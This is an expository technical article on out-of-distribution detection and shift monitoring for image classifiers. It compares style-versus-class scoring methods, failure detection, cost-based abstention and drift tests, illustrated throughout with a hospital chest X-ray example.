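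A detector could therefore score almost perfectly on the older test by recognising how MNIST images look, without any information about which symbols are digits. First-layer statistics separated the letters and clothing in the digits test from MNIST so well that these images must have differed in appearance as well as meaning, although *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD datasets as having only a semantic shift.

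Adding restyled digits to the ID group penalises this shortcut. Of the 45,330 ID images, 10,000 are ordinary MNIST images and the rest are restyled digits. Energy's AUROC averaged 99.8% against the ordinary images alone and 31.6% against the whole ID group, so it must have been about 12% against the restyled digits, far below chance. The same calculation, applied to SEM's results for individual datasets, gives an AUROC of about 86% against the restyled digits.

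Researchers still use the full-spectrum test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it to compare methods that alter activations before scoring. An existing method called ASH did best on the ImageNet versions of the test.

### When subtraction hides an unfamiliar input

SEM's worst result was an AUROC of 52.5%, close to chance, on CIFAR-10 photographs given to the chest X-ray classifier. The Mahalanobis distance reached 77% on the same photographs. They have both unseen classes and an unfamiliar style, so they should be among the easiest inputs to reject.

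The derivation assumes that style contributes equally to the two terms. But a late layer may have discarded part of the style, so that a change of style affects it less than the first layer. Let *S* be the surprise due to class and *N* the surprise due to style, and suppose the late layer keeps a fraction β of the latter. The anomaly score is then

$$(S + \beta N) - N = S - (1-\beta)N$$

The style cancels exactly when β = 1, but an unfamiliar style lowers the anomaly score when β is smaller. The table shows this for the hospital's X-rays, using invented values.

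| X-ray | *S* | *N* | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 3 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Known disease, new scanner | 2 | 23 | 2 | −14.1 |
| Unseen disease, old scanner | 12 | 3 | 12 | 9.9 |
| Unseen disease, new scanner | 12 | 23 | 12 | −4.1 |

With β = 0.3, the unseen disease on the new scanner gets a lower anomaly score than an ordinary X-ray, so the detector accepts it. The score is lower whenever *S* increases by less than (1 − β) times the increase in *N*. A sum or maximum of the two surprises would have flagged the image. The same effect could explain the result on CIFAR-10 photographs, but the paper does not report the two terms separately for them.

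Multiplying the style term by β before subtracting it would fix this example. But estimating β requires images of known classes in new styles, and another style may need a different β.

The subtraction can also cause false alarms if a covariate shift affects the late features but hardly changes the first-layer statistics. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee and colleagues note that blur mainly affects low-level features, whereas elastic distortion, which warps an image as if it were printed on rubber, impairs higher-level ones. A warped photo of a dog could therefore raise the late surprise without a matching rise in the style term.

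### Classes tied to a background

Independence itself fails when a class usually appears in one setting. If *x* consists of $x_s$ and $x_n$ and they are dependent, the subtraction gives

$$\log p(x) - \log p(x_n) = \log p(x_s \mid x_n)$$

which is the probability of the class features given the style, not their overall probability.

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, correlates the type of bird with the background by design. Suppose half the training images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 90% of each on the matching background. A waterbird then has a probability of 0.9 given water and 0.1 given land, so its surprise (the negative natural log of that probability) rises from 0.1 to 2.3 when the background changes from water to land. The anomaly score therefore still depends on the background, even though the bird is equally familiar in both pictures.

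Classifiers trained on such data also use the background as evidence of class. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), a network trained on images in which 90% of the backgrounds matched the bird was 66% accurate when the test images reversed the match. A network trained on images with no link between bird and background reached 90%. The first network's late features probably contain the background as part of the class, which would make the two hard to separate by any subtraction.

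A picture of water with no bird poses the opposite problem, because its style is familiar and SEM has nothing unusual to subtract. Its late features may also resemble those of a waterbird. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested detectors on OOD images that share a background with a training class. When the correlation between bird and background rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the average FPR95 rose from 60% to 74%. At a correlation of 0.7, it was 74% for these images and 37% for OOD images without the familiar backgrounds. Both papers predate SEM, so these figures measure the effect of the dependence on other methods.

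More recent work covers nuisances that would be hard to measure with first-layer statistics. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes images in which a background and an accompanying object both correlate with the class. The average response of an edge filter is a poor indicator of which object is present, so subtracting first-layer statistics would probably not remove the accompanying object's influence.

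### Likelihood ratios from two generative models

SEM's subtraction resembles an earlier correction for generative models. These models learn the probability of whole images. Like CovariateFlow's density, this probability tends to be higher for simple images. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) cites evidence that this probability correlates strongly with how much ordinary compression can shrink the image file.

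*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The model gave handwritten digits a higher probability than new pictures of clothing, so its AUROC for detecting digits was only 9%. Black background pixels, which are easy to predict, dominated the probabilities.

They assumed, as SEM later did, that background and semantic content are independent. To estimate the background term, they trained a second model of the same design on damaged images, in which random replacements had changed about 10% to 20% of the pixels. The damage destroys shapes but leaves general statistics, such as the amount of black. The anomaly score is

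$$\log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{main}}(x)$$

Suppose a shirt has a log-probability of −3,000 under the main model and −3,100 under the background model, while a digit has −1,800 under both. The main model alone ranks the digit as more normal. Subtracting the main model's log-probability from the background model's gives anomaly scores of −100 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, which reverses the ranking.

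| Training data and OOD data | AUROC, probability alone | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing and handwritten digits | 9% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 10% | 93% |
| Known and later-discovered bacteria | 63% | 76% |

The last row uses DNA fragments of 250 letters. The probability of a fragment depended on its share of the letters G and C, much as the probability of an image depended on its black pixels. This share varies widely between bacteria. The ratio was less sensitive to it and did better than all the other methods compared, including a Mahalanobis distance, which scored 53%.

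*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the correction works only if both models capture the background equally well. The amount of damage also matters, and Ren and colleagues tuned it on other OOD data, such as letters for the clothing experiment. Later researchers found that with a variational autoencoder, a different kind of generative model, the ratio detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 27%.

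### Latent variables at several levels

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into latent variables, random quantities that summarise it, and reconstructs the image from them. A hierarchical VAE arranges these variables in levels, with fine detail at the bottom and more general content at the top. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) used these levels to avoid training a background model.

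The first experiment compared how two models, one trained on clothing and the other on digits, responded to the same images. The models' features correlated strongly in early layers and less in later ones. The clothing model could also reconstruct digits surprisingly well, because its low-level features described the edges of digits too.

Their score measures how much worse the model does when it has to guess the detail. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the usual estimate of an image's log-probability, with all latent variables inferred from the image. For $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, the model infers only the levels above *k* and fills in the lowest *k* with what it expects from the higher ones. The anomaly score is

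$$\text{LLR}^{>k} = \mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k}$$

Havtorn and colleagues report the two estimates in bits per pixel, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. For the model of clothing, replacing the lowest level increased the number of bits from 0.420 to 0.476 for clothing and from 0.317 to 0.601 for digits. Digits need fewer bits at first, but their increase is about five times as large. The AUROC for detecting digits rose from 27% with $\mathcal{L}$ alone to 96% with the difference between the two estimates, and to 98% with a more precise estimate of $\mathcal{L}$. For detecting house numbers, the best model, which was trained on CIFAR-10, reached an AUROC of 89%.

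These results use the *k* that gave the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset. For real use, Havtorn and colleagues propose comparing an input with ordinary images at every *k* and keeping the *k* at which the input differs most from them.

They also expect the score to fail if an input differs only in low-level statistics. The score would then be unlikely to flag images from the hospital's new scanner, which is desirable if the detector should respond only to new classes. But in their main tests, Ren and colleagues and Havtorn and colleagues count only ordinary images as ID, so the results don't show how either score ranks a restyled image of a known class against a new class.

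Newer generative models still have the underlying problem. *EigenScore* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, often emphasise low-level statistics over semantic content when they estimate probabilities.

### Keeping several scores to identify the shift

Subtraction discards information that could help identify the shift. In the earlier two-layer example, the new scanner scored (4, 0) and the unseen disease (0, 4), so anyone with both scores could tell the two shifts apart.

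*CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions, computes a separate score for covariate shift. It pools features from intermediate layers and measures how well they fit the 64 leading directions of the training data. A perfect fit scores 1, and the threshold of 0.943 accepts 95% of held-out images from the original collection. A new class could also lower the score if those layers encode more than appearance.

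*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the shift with many numbers. Its argument begins with a theorem about detectors that use a single score. If different inputs can have the same score, there are always two different shifts that leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Suppose images A and B are equally common and both score 3. One shift replaces some A's with B's, and another replaces some B's with A's. No threshold on the score can detect either shift or distinguish between them.

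The theorem shows that such shifts exist, but not that blur and new classes are examples. The same construction works for a list of scores, as long as different inputs can share the same list. More scores can make particular shifts distinguishable, but whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

The paper's method, DISC, uses a diffusion model. It adds noise to an image at several levels $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_N$, has the model remove the noise, and compares each noisy image $x_{\sigma_i}$ with the cleaned one $\hat{x}_{\sigma_i}$ using *M* different measures:

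$$s(x) = \left\{d^{(m)}(x_{\sigma_i},\hat{x}_{\sigma_i})\right\}_{m=1,\ldots,M;\ i=1,\ldots,N}$$

The measures include pixel error, similarity of local structure, a perceptual distance computed with a pretrained network, and differences in texture and frequency. The noise levels work much like layers, because heavy noise hides fine detail and leaves only coarse structure to compare.

The experiments used five kinds of shift for each training set. For CIFAR-10, these were adversarial changes, horizontal flips, black patches, butterflies and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, these were three sets of unusual or corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the kind of shift, either by clustering without labels or with a small classifier trained on labelled examples of all five.

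| Scores used | CIFAR-10, clusters | CIFAR-10, labelled | ImageNet, clusters | ImageNet, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.4% | 49.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Ten standard detectors together | 49.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Diffusion model, pixel error only | 39.7% | 38.2% | 32.8% | 39.1% |
| DISC | 51.2% | 71.3% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

If the five kinds were equally common, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On ImageNet, DISC did far better than the ten detectors together. On CIFAR-10, it led them by half a point with labelled examples, well within the variation between runs. Several scores together can therefore identify a shift better than one, with or without a diffusion model.

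As an ordinary OOD detector, DISC averaged 74% AUROC on ImageNet, compared with 65% for the best standard detector. On CIFAR-10 it reached 83%, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance at 84%.

Using a variety of measures improved accuracy more than using a range of noise levels. In an experiment on ImageNet with labelled examples, using all the measures at all noise levels gave an accuracy of 61%. Using all the measures at only the best noise level gave 57%, while using pixel error alone at all levels gave 39%. Removing any one group of measures lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

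The 62% is DISC's accuracy at naming the particular dataset or alteration, not at telling covariate from semantic shift. Some datasets may be easy to recognise for incidental reasons. For example, CIFAR-10 images have a lower resolution than the 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images in the experiment, and enlarging them would leave an unusually smooth texture. A classifier trained on five kinds of shift would also label a sixth kind as one of the five unless it could abstain.

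DISC needs several passes through a diffusion model for each image, so it is slower than a distance computed in one pass through a classifier. These experiments computed the Mahalanobis distance only at the penultimate layer, so they did not test whether a faster method, pairing an early-layer distance with a late-layer one, could identify the same shifts.

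## Why one threshold mixes harmless and harmful shifts

A harmful shift makes the deployed model's errors more frequent or more serious. Covariate and semantic shifts can each be harmful or harmless. Suppose the hospital's system sends patients home if its classifier finds no disease and refers them to a lung specialist if it finds pneumonia.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | A new scanner changes the contrast, and the classifier still recognises pneumonia | A patient moves and blurs the image, and the classifier labels pneumonia "no disease" |
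| **Semantic shift** | A collapsed lung, absent from training, gets the label "pneumonia", and the patient sees a lung specialist | An unseen disease gets the label "no disease", and the patient goes home |

The collapsed lung gets the wrong label but the right action, since the specialist can find the real cause.

The severity of a shift matters as well as its type. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps. A ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Even the mildest step was harmful, but the network still labelled four in five of those images correctly, and rejecting them all would discard those correct labels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise argues that risks and remedies differ between shifts of the same type.

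### Ten thousand scans

Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 scans. Of these, 9,000 are familiar, 900 show familiar conditions but come from the new scanner, and 100 come from the old scanner but show an unseen disease. A threshold on one distance flags 5% of the familiar scans, 80% of those from the new scanner and 70% of those with the disease. It raises 450 + 720 + 70 = 1,240 alarms, and 70 of them (5.6%) are for scans that show the disease.

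Moving the threshold changes the number of alarms much more than the mix of harmless and harmful shifts among them. The table assumes Gaussian scores with the same spread in every group.

| Familiar scans flagged | New-scanner scans flagged | Disease scans flagged | All alarms | Share concerning the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (20%) | 855 | 91 | 2,746 | 3.3% |
| 450 (5%) | 720 | 70 | 1,240 | 5.6% |
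| 90 (1%) | 507 | 44 | 641 | 6.9% |
| 9 (0.1%) | 246 | 18 | 273 | 6.6% |

The disease accounts for less than 7% of alarms at every threshold. A stricter threshold flags fewer familiar scans, but it also reduces disease alarms faster than new-scanner alarms.

A threshold splits a ranking in two without changing its order. If a scan showing the disease scores 2.2 and a scan from the new scanner scores 2.5, any threshold low enough to flag the first also flags the second. In this example, a random disease scan scores higher than a random new-scanner scan only 41% of the time, whatever the threshold.

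If the hospital knows which scanner took each image, it can set a threshold for each machine. Flagging 5% of the new scanner's scans would cut its alarms from 720 to 45 and raise the disease's share of all alarms to 70 out of 565, or 12%. But someone must first identify the shift and collect ordinary images from the new machine. A separate threshold would also suppress useful alarms if the new scanner made the classifier less accurate.

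### New classes or wrong answers

Researchers disagree about which scans a detector should flag. Most OOD benchmarks reward it for flagging new classes. In failure detection, it should flag whatever the deployed model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier *f* as the set of inputs it labels correctly:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where Ω(*x*) is the true label. They call everything else out-of-model-scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same target.

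Detecting new classes and detecting classifier errors can mean flagging very different sets of scans. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of the 9,000 familiar scans, 10% of the 900 from the new scanner and all 100 with the unseen disease, which makes 450 + 90 + 100 = 640 errors. A perfect detector of new classes would catch only 100 of these errors, while a perfect failure detector would catch all 640 and accept the 810 new-scanner scans that the classifier labels correctly.

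Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by flagging images according to their known origin, using 27 OOD datasets and two networks. On datasets of new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because it accepted every misclassified in-distribution image. It missed even more on covariate shifts and adversarial images.

The share of errors that detecting new classes catches depends on how common those classes are. With equal numbers of ID and new-class images and a 7% error rate on the ID images, perfect detection catches 100 of every 107 errors, or 93%. In the hospital example, where the unseen disease makes up 1% of the scans, it catches 16%.

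Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors. Outside-the-Box, which flags images whose activations fall outside the range of the training activations, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. Ranking detectors by how well they detect OOD images can therefore be a poor guide to how well they detect errors. Removing misclassified training images before fitting the range raised the share of errors Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%.

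### Why MSP does well at finding errors

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) grades detectors by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier labels three of four images correctly and the wrong one ranks third in confidence. Accepting one, two, three and four images, the most confident first, gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%. If the wrong image ranked last, the average would be 6%.

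They compared many scores, including MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on the same vision transformer.

| Training data and test | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 47.0% |

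MSP, or a version averaged over several random passes through the network, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. This makes sense because the classifier is trained to give the right label a high probability, whereas a distance measures how unusual the activations are. MSP was also the least affected by style changes in the ImageNet-OOD experiments.

MSP also needs enough numerical precision. With the usual 32-bit numbers, many of the transformer's top probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers raised the error-detection AUROC from 86% to 95%.

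Averly and Chao tested failure detection on several kinds of covariate shift. They set MSP's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then measured how many shifted images the same threshold accepted. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on more varied images. The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because a classifier had confidently mislabelled them.

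| Shifted images | ResNet-50: labelled correctly | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: labelled correctly | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Renditions | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

Under covariate shift, MSP was generally the best at separating correct from incorrect answers, but it was far from a reliable safeguard. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 misclassified every image, and MSP accepted 82% of them. On sketches, the ResNet-50 labelled only 24% correctly but MSP accepted 66%, so at least 42% of all the sketches were both accepted and mislabelled.

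CLIP was more accurate on renditions, and MSP accepted more of them. This is worse for detecting changes of style but partly an improvement for detecting failures, because more of the accepted answers are correct.

A score can also be bad at detecting new classes because it is good at measuring uncertainty about the label. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have more than one valid label. Low confidence is reasonable for these photographs, but it doesn't mean they show a new class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, logit-based scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

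### What correctness leaves out

Failure detection is clearly defined, but the images to reject depend on the model, which complicates comparisons. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method may improve its AUROC by making the classifier less accurate, if the added errors are easy to detect. AURC reduces this problem because extra errors raise the error rate it measures.

A classifier can also be correct by luck. If it labelled every uniformly grey X-ray "no disease", failure detection would accept that answer for each patient without pneumonia.

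*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different criterion for a system that helps aircraft land. The system accepts an input only if the network's activations contain the meaningful features that its predictions have been shown to rely on. Such a detector could reject the grey X-ray even if the network happened to label it correctly, but engineers must first establish which features matter.

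Correctness also doesn't reflect how harmful an error is. Missing a case of pneumonia and diagnosing pneumonia in a healthy chest each count as one error, though the missed case may be much worse for the patient. Any input from an unseen class also counts as an error, even the collapsed lung that the system referred to the right specialist. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the model's scope more loosely, as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate or "safe". This description allows for differences in harm, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

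### Separate thresholds and different responses

The multi-branch detector for chest X-rays has a threshold for each part of the network, so an engineer can relax the early threshold without changing the late one. But if every alarm leads to the same response, the radiologist still has to find out whether the scanner or the disease caused the alarm.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests a different use of separate thresholds, in decisions made by language models. It applies a stricter threshold only to inputs judged to be shifted, which is useful only if the system can recognise them. In one configuration with an error limit of 10%, this accepted 94% of ordinary inputs and 61% of shifted ones, but the error rate exceeded the limit in 6 of 27 tests. When the stricter threshold was applied to every input, the error rate exceeded the limit in only 2 of 27 tests, but acceptance fell to 84% of ordinary inputs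 and 52% of shifted ones. In another configuration, the separate threshold gave the same results as the ordinary threshold alone.

A decision table uses two scores to choose between responses. The hospital might combine an early-layer and a late-layer distance like this:

| | Late distance ordinary | Late distance high |
|---|---|---|
| **Early distance ordinary** | Use the classifier's answer | Ask a radiologist to look for an unfamiliar disease |
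| **Early distance high** | Use the answer and record the image for a quality check | Check the image quality, then ask a radiologist |

Suppose the late distance gives the same 1,240 alarms as before, and the early distance is high for 5% of familiar scans, 90% of new-scanner scans and 5% of disease scans. If the two alarms are independent within each group, the upper-right cell contains about 428 familiar scans, 72 new-scanner scans and 67 disease scans. Disease scans make up 12% of this cell, twice their share of all 1,240 alarms. Scans in the lower-right cell must still go to a radiologist, because a scan from the new scanner that shows an unseen disease would fall there.

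The table cannot separate every harmful shift from every harmless one. A blur severe enough to hide pneumonia might raise only the early distance, and the system would then use the wrong answer. The hospital would have to check how accurate the classifier is on such images before letting it answer.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested a system that rejects an answer if either its OOD score or its confidence score fails a threshold. Their F1 measure is high when most accepted answers are right and the system accepts most of the ID images that it labels correctly. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP alone had an F1 of 67.42 with near-OOD images and 57.03 with far-OOD images. Adding a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance raised these only to 67.43 and 57.22. These gains are optimistic estimates, since the thresholds were the ones that scored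 best on the same test images.

They also ran a more realistic test with ReAct as the OOD score, setting the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the new classes and then testing on handwritten digits.

| Rule | F1 on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| MSP threshold only | 24.4 |
| ReAct threshold only | 24.9 |
| Both thresholds | 26.0 |
| Both thresholds, chosen on the digits themselves | 31.9 |

Using a second threshold improved on the better single score by about one point, while choosing both thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD data lowered performance by almost six. Li and colleagues did not include covariate-shifted ID images, so their results don't show how well two scores would distinguish a new scanner from an unseen disease.

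Adding the two scores is no more reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* standardised MSP and the Mahalanobis distance and added them. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD.

### Abstaining when the expected cost is too high

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule for when a classifier should abstain. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting an ID input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an OOD one, and let the remaining weight, $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$, be the cost of accepting a misclassified ID input. If *p* is the true probability of the likeliest class, the best rule rejects *x* when

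$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-p) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss from accepting the input, divided by the input's density among ID inputs. It combines the chance of an error with how much more typical the input is of OOD data than of ID data.

With $c_{\text{in}}=0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, an input with *p* = 0.95 and a density ratio of 0.1 has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the classifier answers. If the ratio rises to 0.5, the cost becomes 0.18 and the classifier abstains, even though *p* is the same. The confidence required to answer therefore depends on how likely the input is to be OOD. If accepting OOD inputs has zero cost, the formula becomes Chow's rule, which abstains when *p* is below a fixed threshold.

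Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold on MSP can be arbitrarily bad when new classes appear. Suppose two known diseases are equally likely for every scan, so MSP is always 0.5. Any threshold then accepts all the scans or rejects them all, even if some almost certainly show an unseen disease.

Their rule still charges the same amount for every error of a given kind. A hospital can instead give each action *a* a cost $C(a,y)$ for each true condition *y*, and choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

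$$\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,C(a,y)$$

Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to sending home a patient with pneumonia or an unseen lung disease, 20 to referring a healthy patient to a specialist, and 2 to asking a radiologist about any patient. Sending a healthy patient home or referring a sick one has zero loss.

| Chance of no disease, pneumonia, unseen disease | Send home | Refer to specialist | Ask a radiologist |
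|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | **1** | 19.8 | 2 |
| 90%, 6%, 4% | 10 | 18 | **2** |
| 5%, 70%, 25% | 95 | **1** | 2 |

The scan most likely to contain an unseen disease needs no alarm, because a referral is probably right either way. A radiologist does need to review the scan in the middle row, even though it is much less likely to contain one.

These rules depend on probabilities that are hard to estimate. Narasimhan and colleagues propose one method that inserts existing confidence and OOD scores into their rule, and another that learns from an unlabelled mix of ID and OOD inputs. Some recent work on abstention leaves out new classes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses likelihood ratios but focuses on covariate shift, on the grounds that users of modern image-and-text models can adjust the list of labels. The method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026)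 controlled its chosen risks in simulations of three covariate shifts, even when it had to estimate the shift from data.

Even a perfect density ratio would not be enough to decide what to do about a possible unseen disease, because the decision also depends on how common such diseases are. Suppose a scan is ten times as likely among patients with unseen diseases as among ordinary patients, pneumonia is ruled out, and missing a disease costs 100. If 1% of all scans show an unseen disease, this scan has a 9% chance of showing one, so sending the patient home has an expected cost of 9. If only 0.1% of scans do, the chance is 1% and the expected cost is 1. If a radiologist's opinion costs 2, the hospital should ask for one in the first case and send the patient home in the second, although the scan and its distance from the training data are the same in both.

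## Monitoring a deployed model for shifts that lower its accuracy

A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day can compare a week's images with earlier ones to detect changes too small to show in any single image. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that users of a widely used sepsis-alert system had to switch it off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. A monitor should catch such failures without raising an alarm at every harmless change.

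### Small shifts in large samples

Suppose a distance score has a standard deviation of 1 and the new scanner raises its mean by 0.05. For single images this shift is almost invisible, with an AUROC of 51%. A two-sample test instead calculates how surprising the difference between two groups of images would be if both came from the same distribution. With *n* images in each group, the expected difference in means, divided by its standard error, is

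$$z = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{2/n}} = 0.05\sqrt{n/2}$$

The difference in means, 0.05, divided by its standard error is 0.35 for 100 images and 3.5 for 10,000. A test with a 5% false alarm rate rejects values beyond ±1.96, so it detects the shift about 6% of the time with 100 images and 94% of the time with 10,000. The shift is the same size in both cases, and it may not have lowered the classifier's accuracy. The standard error shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the test eventually detects any difference in means, even a harmless one.

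A disease absent from the training data can also raise the mean score by 0.05, if it appears in 1% of scans and raises their scores by 5. A test on means can't distinguish the disease from the new scanner, but a threshold on single scans would flag most of the patients with the disease.

The size of a difference between distributions is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses, so engineers cannot reliably screen out harmless shifts by setting a minimum size. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the usual drift metrics correlate only weakly with loss of performance. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), likewise warns that shifts found by comparing distributions may not affect performance.

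### Tests on learned representations

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of running two-sample tests on images. They first reduced each image to a few numbers, such as the classifier's softmax probabilities. For each number, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. With *K* numbers, the method raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/*K* (0.005 for the softmax probabilities of ten classes), which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

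In one study, researchers altered handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, rotations and adversarial changes, or removed images of one class. Softmax probabilities were better overall at detecting these shifts than raw pixels, principal components or an autoencoder. The table shows how often the softmax probabilities detected shifts of different sizes.

| Size of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
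|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

When only a tenth of the new images were altered, the test detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single outliers may suit such cases better. A rare disease absent from the training data would be one such case.

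Some of the shifts they detected were harmless. In COIL-100, a collection of 100 objects photographed from all sides, they used half of the viewing angles as the old data and the other half as the new. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes slant differently (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes), but judged this shift harmless too.

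One way to estimate the harm from a shift is to train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. Someone then labels the images it most confidently identifies as new and compares these labels with the deployed model's answers. This took labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, the labelled images may not be typical. If 5% of the new images are badly distorted and the rest look ordinary, the model could fail on every labelled image while its overall accuracy fell by only a few percentage points.

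### Why unlabelled images do not determine accuracy

The accuracy of a classifier *f* depends on two things, how common each input is and how often *f* is right about it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x p(x)\,P(y=f(x)\mid x)$$

Unlabelled images provide information only about *p*(*x*). Suppose two hospitals receive X-rays with the same distribution, and the classifier labels a certain kind of shadow "bacterial pneumonia". At one hospital bacteria cause all these shadows, and at the other a new virus causes half of them. The classifier is right about all of these X-rays at the first hospital but only half at the second, and no calculation on the images alone can reveal the difference. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar example, in which COVID-19 pneumonia appears after deployment as a new class alongside bacterial pneumonia.

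Stronger assumptions make it possible to estimate the error rate after a shift. Suppose the error rate is 4% for patients under 70 and 12% for older ones, and the older group grows from 10% to 50% of patients. If the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate rises from 4.8% to 8%. Weighting the groups by their new shares in this way corrects for covariate shift in the statisticians' sense, so it can't estimate errors on an unseen disease.

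### Tracking errors with labels

If radiologists later confirm the diagnoses, the hospital can monitor the error rate directly. But repeated testing produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on a fresh batch of images every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that with high probability all hold at once, however often someone checks them. Their method has three steps:

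1. Calculate an upper bound $\hat U$ on the model's average loss from labelled data collected before deployment.
2. After each new label, or batch of labels, update a lower bound $\hat L_t$ on the average loss since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when $\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon$, where ε is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate.

If the average loss never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ, such as 5%. This holds for any type of shift, even if the input distribution keeps changing, as long as the loss has a fixed maximum and the observations are independent.

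Suppose the classifier misclassified 5% of 1,000 labelled scans, the upper bound on its error rate is 7.5%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. An alarm then requires the lower bound on the error rate in deployment to exceed 12.5%. The monitor should not raise an alarm if the new scanner increases the true error rate to 8%, but if the rate rises to 20%, the lower bound will eventually pass 12.5% and trigger one.

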